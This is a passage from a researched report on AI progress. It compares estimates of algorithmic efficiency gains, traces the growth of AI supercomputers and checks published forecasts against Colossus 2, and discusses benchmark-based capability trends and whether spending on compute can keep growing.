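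The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the gap between them widened with more compute. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of training compute, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers improved efficiency by 352×. Chinchilla scaling added 3.7×, and everything else they counted added 2.6×. The total is about 3,360× since 2012, or 2.1× a year, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. On this account, much of the steady progress measured in the 2024 study came from two older ideas whose benefits grew as training compute increased.

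It also makes the rate depend on the baseline. For a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year, while the advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2.

The extrapolation is long because the largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. But other work also suggests that algorithmic gains depend on scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reported that three innovations that help at any size saved a combined factor of 3.5 in compute on a model of 165 million parameters, and put the transformer's gain at 10× to 50× at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects simply multiplying compute by algorithms for the same reason. It considers an extreme alternative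 in which better algorithms add nothing until a developer has enough compute to exploit them.

Ho and colleagues had cautioned in 2024 that their results were not compelling evidence that very small models could ever match much larger ones. The study therefore offers little support for Rahman's earlier comment about AGI running on little more than a gaming laptop, though he was also counting on better hardware.

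### Better data and reasoning models

The 2024 study could not separate the gains from better training text from the gains from learning more from the same text. Patel and Han tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs improved it by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved it by 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two factors.

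Patel and Han expected careful filtering to help their small models more than usual, because such models have little capacity to waste on poor text. They also pointed out that many design changes matter mainly because they keep very large runs stable, a benefit that a small experiment can't measure. Their figure is probably a low estimate for frontier models.

Another source of apparent efficiency is distillation, which trains a model on the output of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Whoever trains the smaller model does save compute, but the 3% figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

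Reasoning models add a gain that studies of pre-training don't measure. OpenAI trained o1 to work through problems in many steps before answering. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Berg estimate that o1's likely predecessor, GPT-4o, would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match it on a set of difficult science questions. Their central estimate for Anthropic's models was around ten times. These are one-off jumps on particular benchmarks, and part of each comes from the extra computing the model does when it answers. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

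### Which estimate to use

Several sources give figures near 3× a year, but some of the agreement is coincidental. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates 3.5× from the length of tasks that models can complete, using just two model families to separate out the effect of compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds about 3×, but for the cost of running models, which can fall without the cost of training them changing.

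Studies of recent models tend to give higher figures. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each capability level. One way of weighting the levels gave the 60× in its title. This figure measures how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute, which distillation makes much easier. It is a weaker measure of how quickly the frontier advances.

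In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence on how fast algorithms improve. Ho's best guess was about 10× a year when post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, text prediction | about 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
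| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× | none |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, designs and data | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
| Ho's 2026 judgement | All training | about 10× | 2× to 50× |

The best central estimate for pre-training alone is still about 3× a year. It lies between the estimates from small experiments, which miss gains at scale, and those from benchmark studies, which include some gains from post-training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses the 8.4-month halving time as one of its inputs. For training as a whole, Ho's range of 2× to 50× is the best supported, but its central value of 10× is one expert's judgement. With compute growing 5× a year, that range implies that effective compute grows 10× to 250× a year.

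If algorithmic gains depend on scale, a limit on training compute would also slow algorithmic progress. A cap like the one MIRI proposes would then stay effective for longer than a constant algorithmic improvement of 3× a year suggests. The cap would do less to slow improvements in data or distillation from existing large models.

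## AI supercomputers and the test of the forecasts

Training compute grows when developers connect more chips, use faster ones and run them for longer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) measured how quickly the largest AI supercomputers had grown since 2019 and extended the trends to 2030. Konstantin Pilz of Georgetown University led the study, and Rahman, the third of its four authors, was the contact for its dataset.

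The team defined an AI supercomputer as a system on one campus whose chips can support large-scale AI training. To qualify, a system needed at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time it started operating, so the threshold rises with the leader. The threshold was below 1,000 H100-equivalents (the computing speed of 1,000 NVIDIA H100 chips) until August 2024. By March 2025 it was 2,000, because xAI's Colossus in Memphis had 200,000 chips. A fixed threshold would have excluded most systems from 2019 or included many minor ones from 2025.

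The Top500, the established ranking of supercomputers, was a poor starting point because it relies on voluntary submissions, which cloud companies have little reason to make. It also tests 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The team instead ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows. GPT-4o, a language model, extracted names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites. Merging duplicates left about 2,500 candidates, which people then checked by hand. The team also used the Top500, company announcements and the database of notable models. They did not publish their method for finding Chinese systems because Chinese web pages had disappeared or turned into malware after public reports cited them.

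The search produced 825 entries. Removing planned systems, likely duplicates, and entries that were too small or too uncertain left 470. The growth rates come from the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they started operating.

### Growth of 2.5× a year

| Top-ten systems, 2019 to March 2025 | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit FLOP/s) | 2.5× | 2.4 to 2.7 |
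| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Power | 2.0× | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | 1.8 to 2.1 |

The performance of AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. More chips and better chips contributed about equally, each raising performance by a factor of 1.6 a year (1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56). Power and cost grew more slowly because each new generation of chips delivered more performance per watt and per dollar.

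The leading AI supercomputer in 2019 was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 chips. It ran at 3.46×10^18 FLOP/s, drew 13 megawatts (MW) and cost about $200 million. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, ran at 1.98×10^20 FLOP/s, drew about 300 MW and cost an estimated $7 billion. Performance rose 57-fold in a little over six years, or 1.9× a year. The top-ten trend is steeper because Summit was far above the trend in 2019.

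At first sight, 2.5× a year is too slow to explain training compute that grows 4× to 5×. Training runs also got longer, by about 1.4× a year, but 2.5 × 1.4 is still only 3.5. Pilz and colleagues closed the gap by looking only at company-owned systems, which train nearly all the largest models, and by counting each chip's speed in the fastest number format it supports, because developers had been moving to shorter formats. On that basis performance grew 3.0× a year:

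3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2× a year

An earlier Epoch AI study had found exactly that rate for the largest models between 2018 and 2024. But runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely. If their length kept growing 1.4× a year, the largest would last about 16 months by 2030, longer than is efficient. Once runs stop getting longer, the computing power of the machines has to grow faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

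### Owners, countries and missing machines

Companies owned about 40% of the performance in the dataset in 2019 and 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The United States had about 75% of the total in March 2025 and China about 15%. The most expensive government machines cost about $600 million each, less than a tenth of what Colossus cost. Pilz and colleagues suggested that governments could require companies to report their largest systems, since officials increasingly lack data on their own countries' AI infrastructure.

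The dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, which weakens some findings more than others. The finding that ownership has shifted to companies is the most reliable. Companies disclose less than governments, so their true share is probably even higher than in the dataset.

The country shares are plausible for 2025, but their changes over time are doubtful. The team compared its Chinese total with one from the market research firm IDC and found coverage of 10% to 20%, similar to the dataset as a whole. But coverage rose from 10% to 20% during 2024, so the dataset shows China's total growing 3.5-fold that year, compared with 1.7-fold in IDC's figures. Later evidence supports the 2025 shares. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 had gone to the United States and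 about 10% to China.

The growth rates could be wrong if the dataset is missing some of the largest machines. The team found a plausible machine for only about half of the 25 largest training runs, and it had captured less than 4% of Google's TPUs. In the paper, the leading machine in June 2024 was a Meta system with 24,576 chips. Epoch AI now estimates that a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. Missing a constant share of large machines would not affect the growth rates, but if companies hid a growing share over time, true growth was faster than estimated.

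The power and cost trends have this problem too, and they are also limited because the team calculated most of the figures from chip counts. The team considered its cost estimates accurate to within a factor of three. It did not compare individual companies because it had found only 43% of Meta's H100s and none of Apple's.

### Counting chips from sales and satellites

Epoch AI's newer databases cover more because they do not depend on owners announcing their machines. One database starts with the few chipmakers, most of which publish financial accounts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) describes its first release in January 2026, which used financial reports and analysts' estimates for chips from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI then added estimates of who owns the chips and, in September, who uses them.

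Owners and users differ because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (the former xAI, now part of SpaceX) 0.6 million. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have used the most. xAI had built the largest machine covered by the 2025 paper but had about a third of OpenAI's capacity, so the size of a developer's largest machine is a poor guide to its total compute.

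Epoch AI also has a database of data centres that it tracks with satellite images. According to its *Methodology*, staff count the cooling units and fans in the images and estimate how much heat they can remove. They use this to estimate the power of the computing equipment, and then the number of chips it could run. At a Google site in Omaha, they estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. The staff expect their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026 (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%). It reached that share with far fewer sites than the 2025 dataset because staff look for the largest ones first.

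### The forecasts for 2026 and 2027

Pilz and colleagues took Colossus as their starting point and multiplied by the yearly growth rates. Their forecast was for the leading machine to reach 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026 and 1 million in June 2027. SpaceXAI passed both marks by mid-June 2026 with a second Memphis site, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026):

| | Forecast for June 2026 | Colossus 2 in June 2026 | Forecast for June 2027 |
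|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 1.11 million | 1 million |
| AI chips | 300,000 | 440,000 | 500,000 |
| Power, including cooling | 600 MW | about 1,300 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | about $25 billion | $25 billion |

Two of the Colossus 2 figures need converting to match the paper's definitions. Epoch AI's power figure of 946 MW covers only the computing equipment, and Epoch usually multiplies by 1.4 to account for cooling and other overheads. Its capital cost figure of $35.8 billion includes the buildings, and it attributes about two-thirds of such costs to hardware.

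The units of computing capacity also differ, because the paper's forecast compares chips by their 16-bit speed and the newer database compares them by their 8-bit speed. Both methods give the same number here, since NVIDIA's H100 and the newer chips in Colossus 2 all run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

The definition of a site matters more. The paper counted chips on one continuous campus, whereas Epoch AI now groups buildings up to roughly 10 km apart, whether or not a network joins them. Anthropic and the software company Cursor also use Colossus 2, so it may not work as a single training machine. SpaceX's stock market filing describes the site in phases, the largest of which has at least 220,000 chips, or about 556,000 H100-equivalents. Even if only that phase counted as one machine, the June 2026 forecast would have been slightly too low.

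By late November 2026, Colossus 2 had reached 1.475 million H100-equivalents. The forecast was therefore about a year behind, partly because of an arithmetic error. March 2025 to June 2026 is 15 months, but the published figure includes only 12 months of growth (200,000 × 2.5 = 500,000). Fifteen months of growth would have given about 630,000, which reduces the lag to roughly seven months.

The choice of trend also mattered. The headline rate includes government machines, which grew slowly. Company systems alone grew 3.2× a year in 8-bit performance, and extending that rate from Colossus gives 1.5 million for late November 2026, almost exactly what happened. Choosing this trend now benefits from hindsight, but the authors had noted that company growth rates would lead to higher forecasts. Epoch AI has since found growth of 3.3× a year in the largest single site from August 2024 to mid-2026.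 That estimate uses ten observations, and simulating errors in the data gave rates between 2.3× and 5.1×.

### The forecast for 2030

The paper forecasts that a machine in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts (GW) of power, the output of nine nuclear reactors. The chips look easiest to obtain. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

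The paper's 2030 forecast for power is harder to meet. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should reach 2.26 GW of computing equipment in 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. That is above the paper's forecast of 2 GW for June 2028, but the largest site's power capacity would still have to more than triple in the following two years to meet the 2030 forecast. It grows by about 1.5× a year from Colossus 2 today to Fairwater in 2028, and at that pace the largest site would need about 6 GW in mid-2030.

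On present plans, 9 GW on one campus by 2030 looks too high. A joint report by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI, covered by Modern Power Systems, forecasts only that a leading training run could need more than 4 GW by then. But the largest machine of 2030 may not be on any list yet, because Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has begun, and a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. The record for a single site has also been doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which is more than fast enough to reach 9 GW.

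The cost forecast depends on the power forecast. At Epoch AI's current figure of $26 billion of hardware per gigawatt of computing equipment, a 9 GW site would hold about $195 billion of hardware and a 6 GW site about $130 billion. Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main obstacle and thought developers would respond by spreading training runs over several campuses. If they do, the size of the largest campus will no longer limit how large a model can be.

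### From chips to capabilities

Epoch AI measures models' capability separately from their training compute, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of a study by Ho, Denain and colleagues on combining benchmarks. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because the scale is set by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index.

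According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 that month. From there, the record would have reached about 150 by November 2026 at 6 points a year, or about 167 at 14 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174.

Anyone forecasting from compute alone would have missed the 2024 jump in capabilities, which came from a new way of using compute. Training compute for frontier language models kept growing at about 5× a year, with no matching jump. Epoch AI reports that growth in new chip capacity even slowed, from about 6× in 2023 to 2.5× a year since.

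Compute could explain the acceleration, because reasoning models need a great deal of it to learn from trial and error and to work through long answers. OpenAI's total computing capacity grew 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, and without that growth the company could hardly have trained such models and served them to about a billion users. On this view, total capacity is a better measure than the compute used in the final training run. This explains what happened well, but nobody could have calculated a rate of 14 points a year from a count of chips. The timing also fits only loosely, since another Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out.

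Forecasters who relied on judgement have a mixed record. In a survey of predictions for 2025, Epoch AI found the median forecast about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two others and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Forecasters did worse over the 18 months that Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Professional-standard "superforecasters" and the public were furthest off, AI experts were closer but still too cautious, and company leaders alone were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

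Compared with that record, a compute forecast that ran seven to twelve months late looks respectable. But compute is easier to forecast, because a data centre takes years to plan and build and is visible from space during construction. Compute trends are useful for predicting the resources developers will have, but they are much weaker evidence of what the resulting models will do.

### Whether compute growth can last

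Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Josh You, argues that the leading developers cannot keep growing at their present rate for long. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips, by computing capacity, at the end of 2025. In the paper's illustration, they start at 20%, and their compute grows 4× a year while the world's grows 3×. Their share then doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry produces chips.

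To keep training compute growing 4× a year at that point, the industry would have to more than double its spending annually, even with chips getting cheaper. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, which is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Competition for chips from Google, Meta and SpaceXAI could bring the limit forward. So could customer demand, because chips used to answer customers' questions are unavailable for training the next model.

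The optimistic case rests on revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and a case study by Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to its expansion. Most investors would fund chips that pay for themselves that quickly. But the cloud companies that buy most of the hardware are running out of their own money to spend. In June 2026, investment by five of the largest was on course to exceed the money from their operations by the third quarter. Growth at the same pace would require them to borrow more or their customers to pay much more.

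You's argument points to a slowdown around the end of the decade, not a halt. If spending merely levelled off, developers would still add chips every year, each generation of chips would be faster, and researchers could still find better methods on the machines they had. The effect on capabilities is harder to predict, because capabilities jumped in 2024 without any acceleration in training compute, and another new method could produce a similar jump.
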